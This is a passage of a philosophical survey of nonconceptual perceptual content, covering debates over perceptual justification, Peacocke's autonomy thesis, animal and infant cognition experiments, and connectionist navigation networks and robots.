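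*Perception and Nonconceptual Apprehension* (Cahen, 2010) presents the problem as three plausible claims that cannot all be true: some perceptions give us reasons, only belief-like states give us reasons, and no perception is belief-like. Conceptualists reject the third claim, while defenders of nonconceptual content who want experience to justify beliefs have to reject the second.

Heck points out that contents can support one another without being made of concepts. An experience is correct only if the space around the perceiver is filled in one of the ways specified by what Peacocke calls a scenario. If every one of those ways includes a square tile, the experience is correct only if a square tile is there. The experience therefore supports the judgement that there is one, much as one belief can support another.

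This supplies a justifying relation but doesn't show that the subject grasps it. A photograph of a tile can be accurate only if there was a tile in front of the lens, yet it gives the camera no reason to judge anything. Brewer thinks a person must be able to recognise her reasons as reasons. If her experience is nonconceptual, he argues, she can do this only by an inference about her own mind. She would have to notice that she is in a certain kind of state, know that such states are a reason to believe that the tile is square, and conclude that she has such a reason, which hardly anyone who sees a tile does.

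Peacocke agrees that such an inference would be hopeless, but he denies that his view requires it. His possession condition for "square" ties the concept to the nonconceptual way that squares look, so someone who sees the tile that way and judges that it is square is using the concept correctly. She needs no further premise about her state of mind, just as she needs none to infer "p" from "p and q".

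The transition must also be good, and Peacocke thinks philosophers have to explain why it is. Here, the explanation is that if a figure looks that way and really has the shape it appears to have, it is a square. The person making the judgement doesn't need to know this, just as most people who reason well have never studied logic.

McDowell further objects that a rational person must be able to step back and examine the link between what she sees and what she judges, and that she can't do this if the content of her perception is nonconceptual. Peacocke replies that she can ask herself, "Is something's looking that way a reason to think it is square?" Here "that way" is a concept that refers to something nonconceptual, the way the tile looks. People can think about tiles, which are not made of concepts, and there is no obvious reason why they could not also think about the way a tile looks.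 If asked for her reason, she can say that the tile looks that way.

Brewer argued in 2005 that proposals like Peacocke's still don't explain how a person appreciates her experience as a reason, unless they rely on the idea that some experiences justify beliefs without needing support themselves. But it is unclear whether conceptualists do much better. An ordinary daydream about a square tile has conceptual content, yet it gives no reason to believe that there is a tile. Conceptualists therefore also have to explain why *seeing* that the tile is square gives a reason when imagining it does not, and concepts alone cannot explain this.

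Cahen looks for a broader notion of having a reason. A woman carrying coffee to her office steps around a chair, lifts the mug by its handle and puts it down safely away from the edge of the desk. She acts on how things look to her, and blames herself if she knocks the mug over, but she would struggle to put all her reasons into words. Someone who knows nothing about volcanoes can likewise take the sight of one erupting as a reason to run. Cahen argues that a state can give reasons without being belief-like, and that perception does this by presenting the surroundings in a way the perceiver finds relevant to what to do or believe. In 2019 he again disputed the claim that experiences must share a kind of content with beliefs to justify them.

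In one of his examples, an army sergeant in Mosul feels uneasy and orders his soldiers to stop just before a nearby car bomb explodes. The sergeant's hunches may be right far more often than chance, but he can't point to anything he saw, so a conceptualist can fairly say that he had a reliable feeling but no reason he was aware of. The woman with the coffee is a better example. She may not be able to describe exactly where the handle is, but she can see it, and if someone asks why she reached to the left, she can say that the handle is there.

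Peacocke's reply is stronger than Cahen's for judgements that use simple observational concepts, because it explains why a particular look supports a particular judgement. Cahen's reply has the advantage of covering actions, as well as people who never reflect on their reasons. Together the replies make it doubtful that only conceptual states can give reasons, although neither fully explains what it is for something to seem like a reason to someone.

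The argument from justification also proves less than McDowell wants. Bengson and colleagues accept it but point out that it shows only that *some* perceptual state is conceptual. They distinguish perceptual experience, which presents things as being some way, from sensory awareness, which is only of properties such as colours. A person looking at a hen with exactly 48 visible speckles is aware of the whole pattern, but her experience gives her no immediate reason to believe that there are 48. On their view, her awareness of the pattern is conscious and nonconceptual, and only her experience that the hen has many speckles is conceptual.

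Bengson and colleagues can also use this distinction to answer an objection from Heck. Suppose a yellow object looks red to a viewer, in a shade that nothing has and that she has never seen before. The phrase "that shade" then seems to have nothing to refer to. Bengson and colleagues say that she is aware of the shade itself, although nothing in front of her has it, and that this is enough for her to form a concept of it. Defenders of nonconceptual content could reply that her awareness misleads her about the object, and so already presents the world as being some way. If they are right, Bengson and colleagues have conceded most of what these defenders were arguing for. Otherwise, all the content of perception could still be conceptual, but conscious seeing would include much more than its content.

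### People who already have concepts

Every adult in these arguments has concepts. Ana lacks a concept for one shade of red, but she has the concepts "red", "chip" and "different". The participants in the memory experiments understood that they had to find the same colour again. Peacocke's reply to McDowell explains how a nonconceptual experience can support someone's judgement because she has the concept "square". A nonconceptualist about adult perception can therefore accept all of this evidence and still reject the autonomy thesis, as Peacocke did in 1992. Block's argument extends to infants, but infants who lack colour concepts may still have other concepts. Fineness of grain can show that Ana sees more than she can conceive, but it leaves open whether someone with no concepts would see the chips as being any way at all.

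## Infants, other animals and the possibility of content with no concepts at all

Peacocke's "autonomy thesis" is the claim that a creature with no concepts at all can have states with nonconceptual content. Anyone who hopes to explain how concepts first arise from nonconceptual content, as Cussins does, needs the thesis, because if it is false, a newborn without concepts has no contents to build them from. Bermúdez points out in *The Paradox of Self-Consciousness* that a theorist who only wants to say what it takes to have a concept, as Peacocke did for "square", does not need it.

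### Peacocke's argument

In 1992, Peacocke argued that the thesis is false for spatial content. Put together from Bermúdez's summary and the one in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his argument runs as follows:

1. A creature has states with genuine spatial content only if it grasps its surroundings as at least minimally objective.
2. To do that, it must use those states to build up a single representation of the layout around it and keep this up to date.
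3. To do that, it must be able to recognise places it has been to before and keep track of its own changing position among them.
4. To do that, it must have at least a simple concept of itself.
5. So a creature with no concepts has no states with genuine spatial content.

Suppose a dog buries a bone beside a gatepost, walks round the barn and comes back from the other side. The post was to the right of the barn and is now to the left. If the dog sees the post as being at a place, rather than merely responding to a post-shaped patch, it should be able to treat this as the place where it left the bone. To do that, it has to allow for its own movement. Peacocke thought it could do so only by representing something like "I was over there and now I am here", in which "I" expresses a concept.

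The argument belongs to a tradition going back to Kant, in which awareness of an objective world and awareness of oneself depend on each other. In his version, Strawson considered a creature that experiences only red patches, flashes, whistles and tickles. Nothing in this experience would distinguish a whistle from hearing it, so Strawson doubted that the experience would be *of* anything. He concluded that a subject of experience must be able to recognise its experiences as its own, which requires concepts.

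Peacocke later limited his claim. In a 1994 reply that Hutto reports, he said he rejected autonomy only for scenario content, which consists of ways of filling the space around the perceiver. The feature-placing contents of Cussins's marine animal could still exist without concepts. This doesn't help anyone who thinks that an infant sees a mug half a metre away, because that is scenario content.

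### The step Bermúdez rejects

Bermúdez first challenged the argument in 1994 and developed his reply in the 1998 book. He accepts the first three steps and denies the fourth. Because he thinks only language users have concepts, if he accepted the fourth step he would have to conclude that no infant or nonhuman animal sees anything as being anywhere. Someone who doesn't tie concepts to language could accept the whole argument and conclude that the dog has a simple concept of itself.

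He could have objected earlier in the argument. The philosopher John Campbell describes notions such as "within reach" and "too heavy to lift", which a creature can grasp simply by grasping what they imply for its own actions. A dog might get around using such notions, without a mental map. Bermúdez finds this account too weak because it groups an animal that can work out a new shortcut with one that can only approach what it sees.

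Bermúdez replaces the first-person concept with what he calls a nonconceptual point of view. A creature has one if it is aware of taking a particular route through the world as it takes it. For this, it must first be able to separate an experience from what it is an experience of. Bermúdez imagines a creature that lives in a continuous present, so that everything it meets is new to it. This creature could not treat anything as existing apart from its current experience. A creature that recognises something from an earlier occasion can do so, provided that the thing is outside itself. Recognising an itch isn't enough, because itches don't exist when nobody feels them. Bermúdez suggests that the simplest things a creature can recognise in the right way are places, which it can identify by features it finds there, such as the smell of water.

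The creature also needs some grasp of space. An animal might go from one familiar smell to the next without any idea that places stay put while the things in them move. Bermúdez thinks an animal has this idea if it can think of different routes to one place, keep track of how its movements change where things are relative to it, and think of a place separately from what it finds there.

None of this obviously requires a concept of oneself. A car's navigation screen may keep the car at the centre and slide the map underneath it. Without the arrow that stands for the car, the map would still move correctly and the directions would still be right. The philosopher Kristina Musholt similarly argues that the self is implicit in how perception presents things and is not one of the things it represents, so such states are not yet forms of self-consciousness. *Self-concernment without self-reference*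 defends the older view that self-consciousness requires self-concepts, partly by appeal to the generality constraint. Both views conflict with Bermúdez's claim to have found a primitive form of self-consciousness. Neither supports Peacocke's fourth step, though, because if the self can remain implicit, an animal can keep its map up to date without a concept of itself.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Peacocke came to accept the autonomy thesis in 2002 because he thought a creature could have the abilities in question without any first-person notion. In a 2014 book, he describes a "nonconceptual parent" of the concept "I".

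### Rats, dogs and shortcuts

Bermúdez relies heavily on experiments to show that animals without language meet the first three steps. An animal can seem to have a map when it has only learned a string of movements, such as a left turn followed by a right turn. It may also be responding to something that varies with position, as a homing pigeon would be if it steered by the strength of the earth's magnetic field.

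In 1946, Edward Tolman and two colleagues separated learning places from learning movements. They started rats from opposite ends of a cross-shaped maze on alternate trials. One group always found food in the same arm, so they had to turn left on some trials and right on others. The other group always had to make the same turn, which took them to different arms. The first group learned much faster. Many later researchers doubted Tolman's conclusion that animals generally learn places more easily than movements, but no single turn could have taken the first group to the food on more than half the trials.

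The experiments in the table test for the three abilities that Bermúdez associates with a grasp of space.

| Animal | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rats | Three routes lead to food, and the experimenters block the shortest one at a point after the middle one has rejoined it | The rats skip the middle route and take the longest |
| Rats | They explore a maze for days without any reward, then find food at the end | The next day they take the most direct path |
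| Alsatian dogs | On a lead, they see meat at two places, neither of which is visible from the other | Once free, they go to one and then straight across to the other in 96 per cent of trials |
| A young chimpanzee | An experimenter carries it around while hiding food in 18 places | It collects almost all the food by an efficient route of its own |
| Human infants | They see an object go into one of two containers, but have to crawl round to the opposite side to reach it | They can find it, although its container is now on their other side |

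The dogs are probably the best test of Peacocke's third step. There was meat 40 metres from the starting point in one direction and 24 metres away in another, and the two places were about 23 metres apart. A dog that knew only the paths it had walked would have had to go back through the starting point, a trip of 64 metres. To take the shortcut, a dog had to combine what it had learned on the two paths and allow for its current position.

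One could say that the dog has concepts of itself and of the two places, that it represents them nonconceptually, or that it represents nothing and has only a well-tuned tendency to move. The last description doesn't easily explain the direction in which the dog sets off, since nobody had ever rewarded it for walking that way and it couldn't see the meat. The dog might have smelled the meat, but smell is a less likely explanation of the chimpanzee's efficient tour of 18 places. In both cases, the natural explanation is that the animal is right about where the food is and could have been wrong.

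It is harder to choose between the other two descriptions, but a distinction Peacocke drew in 2001 helps. A creature that can find out about itself only through perception, memory and its map of the area can register that it is in front of a lake or that there is a wood behind it. A person can also think that she rolled over four times in her sleep, or that she existed at times she knows nothing about. Peacocke holds that only someone who can think of herself in such open-ended ways has a full conception of herself as one object among others. There is no evidence that the dogs can do this, and they don't need to in order to find the meat. The fourth step therefore looks false if "a concept of oneself" means a conception like this, but it is true and trivial if the phrase means anything that lets an animal allow for its own movements.

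Bermúdez's requirement that recognition of places be *conscious* has less support than the rest of his proposal, because an animal's route through a maze doesn't show whether it consciously remembers having been there before.

### Evans on unconscious information

Evans took a middle position, accepting the autonomy thesis for content but rejecting it for experience. He thought that animals have states with nonconceptual content, and one of his examples is a rat that swims toward a sound. When such a state is suitably linked to the rat's movements, it has spatial content for the rat. But Evans denied that this gives the rat a conscious experience. For that, he said, the information must also feed into "a thinking, concept-applying and reasoning system".

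Evans's example was blindsight. People with damage to the visual part of the brain may report seeing nothing in part of their visual field, yet guess what is there correctly far more often than chance. They believe they are only guessing, and they don't use the information when they decide what to do. Evans took this to show that information can affect behaviour without being conscious.

In *Nonconceptual Content and the Nature of Perceptual Experience*, Bermúdez and Macpherson argue that Evans has the explanation backwards. Perhaps blindsighted people fail to use the information in their reasoning because they don't experience it. If so, that failure doesn't explain why the information is unconscious, and the example gives no reason to think that an animal without a reasoning system has no experiences.

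Evans also relied on the intuition that a subject of experience must have thoughts. Bermúdez and Macpherson reply that this depends on what counts as a thought. If thinking requires concepts by definition, ordinary intuition doesn't support the claim, since people commonly suppose a creature can feel things without thinking about them. If thinking requires only that we can explain a creature's behavior by its desires and how it takes things to be, many animals think. They trace the difficulty to two parts of Evans's philosophy. He explained ways of thinking about things by practical abilities that animals share, such as tracking an object or finding one's way to a place. But he also inherited from Kant and Strawson the belief that consciousness requires self-consciousness and a grasp of an objective world, which led him to reserve consciousness for reasoning persons.

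Bermúdez and Macpherson are right that blindsight doesn't support such a general claim. They propose instead that a perceptual state is an experience when it presents information in a form the subject can use to initiate and control action. This also needs some restriction, because DF, a patient who can post a card through a slot whose orientation she can't report, uses visual information to control her hand, apparently without experiencing it. They could reply that the information isn't available for a wide enough range of her actions, but then the main question about animals is how wide the range must be.

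Unconscious content would be enough to make the autonomy thesis true as Peacocke stated it. But it would not satisfy Cussins, who starts from experience, and it would leave open whether the mug looks any way to the infant.

### What infants expect of a hidden box

Infants can't report what they see, so psychologists measure how long infants look at a display. The psychologists show an infant the same display until it loses interest, which they call habituation, and then change something. If the infant looks for longer, it has probably noticed a difference.

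In one experiment that Bermúdez describes, three-month-olds first got used to two objects, one with a natural shape and a single colour and the other an odd combination of parts that looked rather like a lampshade. An experimenter then picked up each object, which either rose in one piece or came apart. The infants seemed more surprised when it came apart, even when it was the lampshade-like object. In another experiment, a block hid the middle of a rod. Infants seemed to see the visible ends as parts of a single rod when the ends moved together, but not when they were still. Elizabeth Spelke, whose laboratory did much of this work, concluded that infants divide what they see into separate bodies according to a few principles. For example, they treat touching surfaces as parts of one thing and expect things to follow continuous paths.

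Renée Baillargeon's 1987 drawbridge experiment concerns a further principle, that two things can't be in the same place at once. Infants aged four and a half months watched a screen swing up from a table and over, through 180 degrees, until they lost interest. Baillargeon then put a box behind the screen, which hid the box from view once it had risen 60 degrees. On some trials the screen stopped at the box, after turning 112 degrees, and on others it turned the full 180 degrees, as though the box had vanished. The infants looked longer at the full rotation, although they had already tired of that movement. Infants aged three and a half months did the same if they had lost interest quickly. When there was no box, infants showed no such preference.

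Susan Rivera, Ann Wakeley and Jonas Langer challenged this interpretation in 1999. They left out the habituation phase and found that infants looked longer at the full rotation by about the same amount whether or not a box was in the way. They concluded that infants prefer to watch more movement. Other critics have suggested that infants who haven't fully lost interest in a familiar movement prefer to keep watching it. A preference for movement doesn't explain why the box made a difference in Baillargeon's experiments, where the infants had already seen the full rotation many times. But the criticisms are serious enough that a theory of infant minds shouldn't rest on the drawbridge alone. These doubts don't apply to the lampshade and the rod, which don't involve a swinging screen.

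If the critics are right, the infants' looking is not evidence that they represent a hidden box, but they may still see the screen as a moving surface. To deny that their perception has any content would take a further argument, such as Hutto and Myin's. Bermúdez's reason for attributing content to them is that infants who saw only unconnected patches of colour would have had no reason to be surprised when the lampshade came apart.

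Spelke thinks the infants have concepts. In 1988, she wrote that infants pick out objects through a mechanism of thought, and that its principles are an initial theory of the physical world, which defines a first concept of an object. On this reading, the infants see that the box is an object, infer that nothing can pass through it, and are surprised when the screen seems to do so.

Bermúdez replies that having an expectation doesn't amount to drawing an inference. If an infant were surprised when something passed through a shadow, he says, it would be strange to accuse the infant of making an unjustified judgement. Its visual system probably doesn't distinguish shadows from solid things well enough. He contrasts this with an experiment by Susan Carey in which four-year-olds learned that people have a green thing inside them called a spleen. Carey then showed the children a toy mechanical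 monkey and a live worm and asked which was more likely to have a spleen. They chose the worm, although the monkey looks much more like a person. The children seem to have reasoned from the fact that the worm is alive, and it is hard to describe what they did without mentioning concepts.

The contrast is convincing. Bermúdez also argues that only language users can have reasons of this kind, but the case against Spelke's reading doesn't depend on that. If infants track objects with a specialised system cut off from the rest of their thinking, its representations fail the generality constraint whether or not concepts require speech. Ronald Chrisley, whom Hutto quotes, gives the example of an infant that might be able to represent a glass in front of it, and its mother behind it when it hears her voice, but not a glass behind it. Chrisley presents this infant as one that can't yet think of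 unseen objects, so if Baillargeon's results hold up, the example fits only younger infants or more limited tasks. Infants of eight months do still have trouble with hidden things. After finding a toy in one place several times, they will look there again even when they have just watched someone hide it elsewhere, perhaps partly because they can't yet stop themselves from repeating a successful movement.

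Even if we describe infants' perception as nonconceptual, we have to specify what they see, and saying that they see "objects" may attribute too much to them. Objects are solid, have weight and go on existing unseen, among other things. Bermúdez thinks a creature perceives objects only to the extent that it is sensitive to such properties. At three months an infant may see only bounded things that hold together and move as a unit. As it becomes sensitive to more of these properties, and learns to use this sensitivity when it handles things, "object" describes what it sees more accurately.

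### Quantities that do not recombine

Many animals have a rough sense of number. In 1983, Warren Meck and Russell Church trained rats to press one lever after two bursts of sound and another after eight. When tested with numbers in between, the rats were equally likely to press either lever after four bursts. Four is twice two and half of eight, so the rats seem to have compared the numbers by ratio rather than by difference, which would have put the midpoint at five. In 1998, Elizabeth Brannon and Herbert Terrace reported that rhesus monkeys trained to order groups of one to four items by number could also order pairs of groups with five to nine items. Human infants have a similar sense. Fei Xu and Elizabeth Spelke found in 2000 that six-month-olds can tell 8 dots from 16 but not from 12.

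Psychologists explain this pattern by supposing that the brain represents a quantity by something that grows with it, as mercury rises in a thermometer. They also suppose that the representation becomes less precise as the quantity gets larger. Whether an animal can distinguish two quantities therefore depends mainly on their ratio. Jacob Beck argued in 2012 that such states, which he calls analog magnitude states, have nonconceptual content because they don't recombine as concepts do.

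Suppose a pigeon can tell two numbers of pecks apart only if the smaller is no more than 85 per cent of the larger. (The figure is invented, but the pattern is real.) It can then represent that 40 pecks are fewer than 50 (80 per cent) and that 38 are fewer than 47 (81 per cent). If these states had separate parts for the numbers, the pigeon should also be able to represent that 38 are fewer than 40 and that 47 are fewer than 50. It can't, because those ratios are 95 and 94 per cent. The pigeon seems to have all the parts of the new thoughts but can't combine them.

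Grey and Gillett both replied in 2014, and Beck answered them the same year. A critic might say that the pigeon can combine the parts but can't tell whether the result is true. A short-sighted person looking at a distant sign can't tell an E from an F, but she can still think that the letter is an E. Poor discrimination alone therefore doesn't violate the generality constraint.

However, the short-sighted person has other ways to use her thought, such as walking up to the sign or asking someone. As far as anyone knows, the pigeon has no other way to deal with numbers, so nothing it could do would express the thought that 47 is less than 50. Insisting that it can still have this thought credits it with an ability that makes no difference to it. Beck's argument therefore seems sound for an animal whose only access to number is this rough sense. It is weaker for adult humans, who have the same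 sense but can also count.

One could instead describe the rats' behaviour without mentioning content, by saying that a mechanism fills up a little with each sound and triggers a lever press at a certain level. The monkeys' behaviour is harder to describe this way, because Brannon and Terrace varied the size, shape and colour of the items so that number was the only visible feature that reliably indicated the right order.

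### Burge and the constancies of perception

In *Origins of Objectivity* (2010), Tyler Burge rejects Peacocke's argument at an earlier step than Bermúdez does. He thinks Kant's successors, including Strawson and Evans, wrongly assumed that a creature can't perceive an objective world unless it can represent some of the general conditions that make objectivity possible, such as the difference between how things are and how they seem. Burge thinks a creature can perceive an object without understanding what makes it objective, and that most perceivers lack this understanding.

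According to Burge, perception requires constancy. When someone carries a white mug from a sunny window into a dark corner, much less light reaches the eye from it, but the mug still looks white. When the mug moves away, its image on the retina shrinks, but the mug doesn't seem to shrink. The visual system separates the mug's own properties from the effects of lighting and distance. Burge thinks this separation distinguishes perceiving something from merely registering a stimulus, as a bacterium does when it responds to a chemical. Animals need no concepts for constancy, and even some insects have it.

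This is attractive because it explains how a state can concern the mug itself even though its subject knows nothing about objectivity. It also fits the position Peacocke reached in 2001, which distinguishes objective content from content that its subject *conceives of* as objective. Suppose someone wants to know whether three posts are in a straight line. She can look, walk round them or stretch a string between them, and if none of these works, she can invent another method. She understands that she could discover the same fact in any number of ways. An animal may see that the posts are in line but have no way of finding out except by looking and remembering. Its perception is still correct or incorrect depending on where the posts are.

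Peacocke uses the distinction to argue against McDowell, who accepts that animals are perceptually sensitive to their surroundings but attributes to them only a "proto-subjectivity". On McDowell's view, a cat can't see a surface as being at a certain distance in the same sense as an adult human can. Peacocke finds this very hard to accept, but he agrees that the cat doesn't conceive of the surface as part of an objective world.

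One may still doubt that constancy is enough for content. Many cameras correct automatically for the colour of the light, so a white mug comes out white in both sunshine and yellow lamplight, but few people would say that a camera perceives the mug. Burge can answer that the camera has no needs and does nothing with the result, whereas an animal uses what it perceives to get food and avoid danger. He also relies on the success of vision science, which explains what animals see in terms of states that can be accurate or inaccurate. Those who deny that simple minds have content think the same science can do without such states, so this part of the dispute again depends on whether content explains anything that biological function does not.

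### Ants, bees and the search for a creature without concepts

To show that the autonomy thesis is true, one needs a creature that has content but no concepts at all. Showing that a particular state is nonconceptual isn't enough, because the pigeon's sense of number may not recombine and yet the pigeon might have concepts of other things.

Whether any creature represents the world without having concepts depends on the standard for having a concept. On the weakest standard there may be no such creature, but if concepts require speech, any animal that represents the world qualifies. Bermúdez applies the speech requirement to early humans. On the dates he uses, our ancestors were making stone tools about two million years ago, but language appeared only about 300,000 years ago. He concludes that the toolmakers must have represented the world without concepts. But someone who finds it incredible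 that they made stone tools without any concept of a stone has at least as much reason to reject the link between concepts and speech as to accept his conclusion.

By the standards in between, the animals for which the evidence of content is strongest also tend to be those most likely to have some concepts. Roskies argues that humans and animals share nonconceptual content, but also that some animals have beliefs and desires. She rejects Donald Davidson's argument that beliefs require a concept of belief, and therefore language. If she is right, and if beliefs have conceptual content, the chimpanzee that collected the food may have concepts. Infants raise a similar doubt because they will soon have concepts, but it is milder, since what an infant sees now can hardly depend on what it will learn later.

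The desert ant *Cataglyphis*, a much simpler animal, wanders over bare ground in search of food and then runs almost straight back to its nest. In 2006, Matthias Wittlinger, Rüdiger Wehner and Harald Wolf tested how it knows when to stop. They trained ants to walk 10 metres along a channel from the nest to some food. There they glued stilts of pig bristle to the legs of some ants, shortened the legs of others, and let them run home in a second channel. Ants with normal legs began to search for the nest after about 10 metres. Those on stilts ran about 15 metres before they searched, and those with shortened legs stopped after about 6. When the altered ants later walked both ways on their altered legs, both groups got the distance about right.

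The ants evidently measure distance by their strides. They also keep track of direction, so they always have a record of which way the nest lies and how far off it is. This record depends on their own changing position, so they meet part of Peacocke's third condition. But on ground without landmarks they don't seem to have a map. If someone moves an ant from the food to another spot, it runs in the direction and for the distance that would have taken it home from the food, then searches there for the nest. It has no other route in mind and can't recognise that it is in the wrong place. By the conditions that both Peacocke and Bermúdez accept, the ant's record has no genuine spatial content.

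The psychologist Randy Gallistel would disagree, because he holds that all animals from insects upward have maps that preserve distances and angles. On his account, they build these maps by combining a running record of their own position with what they perceive from each place. Bermúdez replies that the maps are records in the nervous system and don't show what the animal is aware of. That is a fair reply if the question is about experience, but it doesn't show that the records lack the kind of content that early vision may have.

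Hardly anyone would credit ants with a concept of distance, so their states have either nonconceptual content or none. One could say that the ants on stilts were wrong about how far they had gone. Their legs worked, and they ran exactly as far as they should have if each stride had still been the usual length, so the mistake would be in what they registered, not in how they responded. But as with the frog and the fly, one could also say that the ants recorded the number of strides, which they had counted correctly. An experiment published by Sandra Wohlgemuth and colleagues in 2001 favours distance. They trained ants to walk over a series of hills and tested them on flat ground. The ants ran the horizontal distance to the nest, not the longer distance they had walked up and down. Someone who denies that ants' states have content can accept all this and say that the mechanism exists to bring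 the ant home and failed to do so when the ants were on stilts.

Honeybees may be a better case for the autonomy thesis. In 2005, Randolf Menzel and colleagues released bees at places the bees did not expect to be and tracked them by radar. The bees first flew the way they would have flown before the move, as an ant would. After searching for a while, they flew straight home from wherever they were, some by way of the feeding station. If they used a map to do this, they recognised where they were and worked out new routes, as Peacocke's second and third conditions require. It would then be very hard to argue that they needed a concept of themselves to do it. Other researchers think the bees could have found their way using remembered directions and the look of familiar landmarks, without combining these into a map.

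## Neural networks, robots and language models

Researchers disagree about whether honeybees have maps partly because nobody can examine a bee's nervous system in enough detail to check. Someone who builds an artificial neural network can inspect all of its internal states, change one and see what happens. The builder also knows how the network began, usually with arbitrary connection strengths that are clearly not concepts. This makes networks a good place to look for contents that come before concepts, and Cussins first proposed his theory with them in mind.

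### Cussins's case for networks

In classical artificial intelligence, a program applies rules to symbols. A classical program for a household robot might contain the symbol MUG, a rule that connects it with LIQUID, and a link from the camera that switches the symbol on. In 1990, Cussins objected that this approach takes its theory of representation from logic, and that all its explanations are therefore "conceptualist", meaning that they explain what someone does by relations among concepts, and between concepts and the senses or muscles. Such a program may show how a person who has the concept of a mug reasons about mugs, but it can't show how anyone came to have the concept, because the explanation has to start with some concepts already in place.

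A neural network consists of many simple units that pass numbers to one another, and training adjusts the strengths of the connections between them. In *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, Smolensky suggested that the numbers passed between units correspond to features finer-grained than the concepts people consciously use to describe a task. In a network that has learned to recognise mugs, for example, perhaps no unit stands for mugs, and each responds to some combination of curve and shading that has no name. Cussins thought that a psychology whose basic contents are nonconceptual would suit such systems. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he took his ability-based account of experience, which concerns the whole person, to fit naturally with networks at the subpersonal level.

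This seems to confuse contents with their vehicles, the symbols or patterns of activity that carry them. Shea (2007), in *Content and its vehicles in connectionist systems*, urges theorists to be explicit about what they think carries content in a network. Once they are, it is hard to see why one sort of vehicle should go with one sort of content. A robot can run a classical program that has a symbol for zero-crossings without having the concept of a zero-crossing. And *Radical Connectionism Thinking With Not In Language* argues that the vehicles in networks can have highly abstract content although they aren't symbols. If both claims are right, we couldn't learn whether the brain's contents are conceptual by discovering that it is a network.

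One might try to restore the link by arguing that concepts need symbols. *Concepts, Connectionism, and the Language of Thought* argues from our ordinary idea of ourselves as thinkers to a language of thought, a system of inner symbols structured like sentences, and then argues that connectionism is opposed to such a language. If so, a true connectionist network would have no concepts, and any content it had would be nonconceptual. But this conclusion is too strong for Cussins, who needs networks that begin without concepts to be able to acquire them later, which this argument rules out.

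A more modest defence is that networks let researchers watch representations become more like concepts. Chrisley and Holland point out that in a symbolic program, linking one symbol to a set of sensations doesn't limit what the programmer may link to another symbol. In a network, similar patterns of activity tend to have similar effects, so the network has to learn to distinguish two things, and it may succeed only partly. A network therefore has to learn to represent something consistently, and researchers can measure this as it develops, though it doesn't show that the network's contents are nonconceptual.

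### A network that learns its way around

A simulated agent on a nine-by-nine grid uses Chrisley and Holland's network, the Connectionist Navigational Map. On each square the agent has a sensation of four binary digits, such as 1001. Only 16 sensations are possible for the 81 squares, so many squares give the same sensation. The agent always faces north and can move to any of the eight squares around it.

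The network receives a location code, which is a pattern of activity across five units, together with a code for a move. It then does two things:

1. From the location code and the move, it produces a new location code.
2. From the new location code, it predicts the sensation the agent would have after the move.

The new code becomes the input for the next move, so the network can go through a whole route without the agent taking a step. It learns by rehearsing a remembered route of about 30 moves that the agent has already made, while the training procedure changes the connections to reduce the errors in its predictions. This took about 16,000 rounds on average. The network never receives the agent's current sensation as an input, so it has to rely on its own codes to predict what comes next.

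At first the network tends to produce a different code each time the agent returns to the same square. Chrisley and Holland say that it represents a square *systematically* if it has one code, or several with nearly the same effects, that is normally active when and only when the agent is on that square. To calculate their score for objectivity, they take how similar the codes for one square are in their effects, on average, and subtract how similar the codes for different squares are. If codes for the same square led to the same predictions 80 per cent of the time, and codes for different squares did so 30 per cent of the time, the score would be 50. (These figures are invented.)

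The experiments concerned two squares that feel the same but have different neighbours:

| Square | Sensation there | One step north | One step east | One step south | One step west |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1001 | 0100 | 1000 | 1001 | 0010 |
| B | 1001 | 1111 | 1010 | 1100 | 1000 |

A network that registers only how a square feels will confuse A with B. Chrisley and Holland trained the network on seven routes, each of which visited both squares four times. The routes that produced the most systematic codes always entered a square from the same direction but left it in different directions. Leaving in different directions exposed the network to the differences between the surroundings of A and B, and arriving from the same direction made it easier to produce the same code each time. Routes that did the reverse gave negative scores, meaning that codes for different squares were more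 alike in their effects than codes for the same square.

On the best routes, the network could also predict the results of moves it had not practised at that point in the route. Suppose the route went east from A on the first visit and south on the second. If the network was given a move south on the first visit instead, it still predicted the right sensation. Each of its four codes for A had needed to produce only one correct prediction, but each could produce all four, so the network had done more than memorise a list of moves and sensations.

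Chrisley and Holland expected routes that both entered and left in different directions to come second, but these scored near the bottom. They tried only one such route, in one small grid, so the result is weak evidence. But it matters for Cussins, who explains objectivity by the crossing of many trails, because it suggests that having many ways to reach a place isn't enough. The system must also discover that they all lead to the same place, and variety can make this harder.

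Human beings are good at this. Chrisley and Holland imagine that a speaker leaves a lecture theatre in Skövde, Sweden, and that the audience quickly redecorates it to look like one he knows in Brighton. The speaker would be puzzled when he came back, but he wouldn't conclude that he was in Brighton. He knows where the room is from its relation to the corridor and the town, just as the network's best codes depend on the squares around A.

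### Contents that "that"-clauses cannot express

We usually specify what someone thinks with a "that" clause, as in "Ana believes that her neighbour is a bachelor". *Taking embodiment seriously* (1994) argues that such clauses can't specify nonconceptual content, and that theorists should borrow ideas from robotics to find another way to do so. *Non-conceptual psychological explanation* (Chrisley, 1996) defends the same claim and adds that any successful alternative must use computational concepts.

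Suppose we say the network represents that it is on square A. The word "it" suggests that the network distinguishes itself from its surroundings, and "square A" suggests that it thinks of one position among 81. We have no reason to attribute either idea to the network. Simpler words won't help much, because any words we choose will express our own concepts, and the clause will present those concepts as the network's.

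We could instead specify a code for A by its row in the table, which lists what the code leads the network to predict after each move. This is close to Cussins's method of referring to abilities, but more exact than a phrase like "drinkable-from". We can do this only because the network is so simple, and nobody could write out the corresponding row for an infant looking at a mug.

Chrisley and Joel Parthemore therefore proposed specifying the content of visual experience with pictures, which they would produce with the help of an artificial agent that perceives and acts. They took first steps toward using a robot in this way to specify the nonconceptual content of the visual experience of a hypothetical organism that the robot models. A photograph records the light that reaches one point, so it leaves out what the perceiver expects to find on looking elsewhere. A robot can learn such expectations.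 Suppose its camera is sharp only at the centre of its view, and it has learned what it would receive if it turned the camera in each direction. A picture assembled from those expectations would be detailed throughout, and it would still show a chair that somebody had just removed from behind the robot. In both respects it may be closer than any photograph to how a room seems to the person standing in it.

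The robot need not see anything for this to work. *Synthetic Phenomenology* distinguishes using an artefact to help specify experiences, whoever has them, from describing the experiences that an artefact itself has or models. Calì notes that synthetic phenomenology will sound odd to people who think only a biological agent can have appearances, and disputable to those who think only a first-person description can capture experience. The first worry doesn't affect a robot that serves merely as a tool, but the second does, because somebody has to judge whether the picture is right. An adult could compare the picture with how things look to her, but for an infant, researchers could check only whether it helps to predict what the infant does.

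### Four questions for an agent without language

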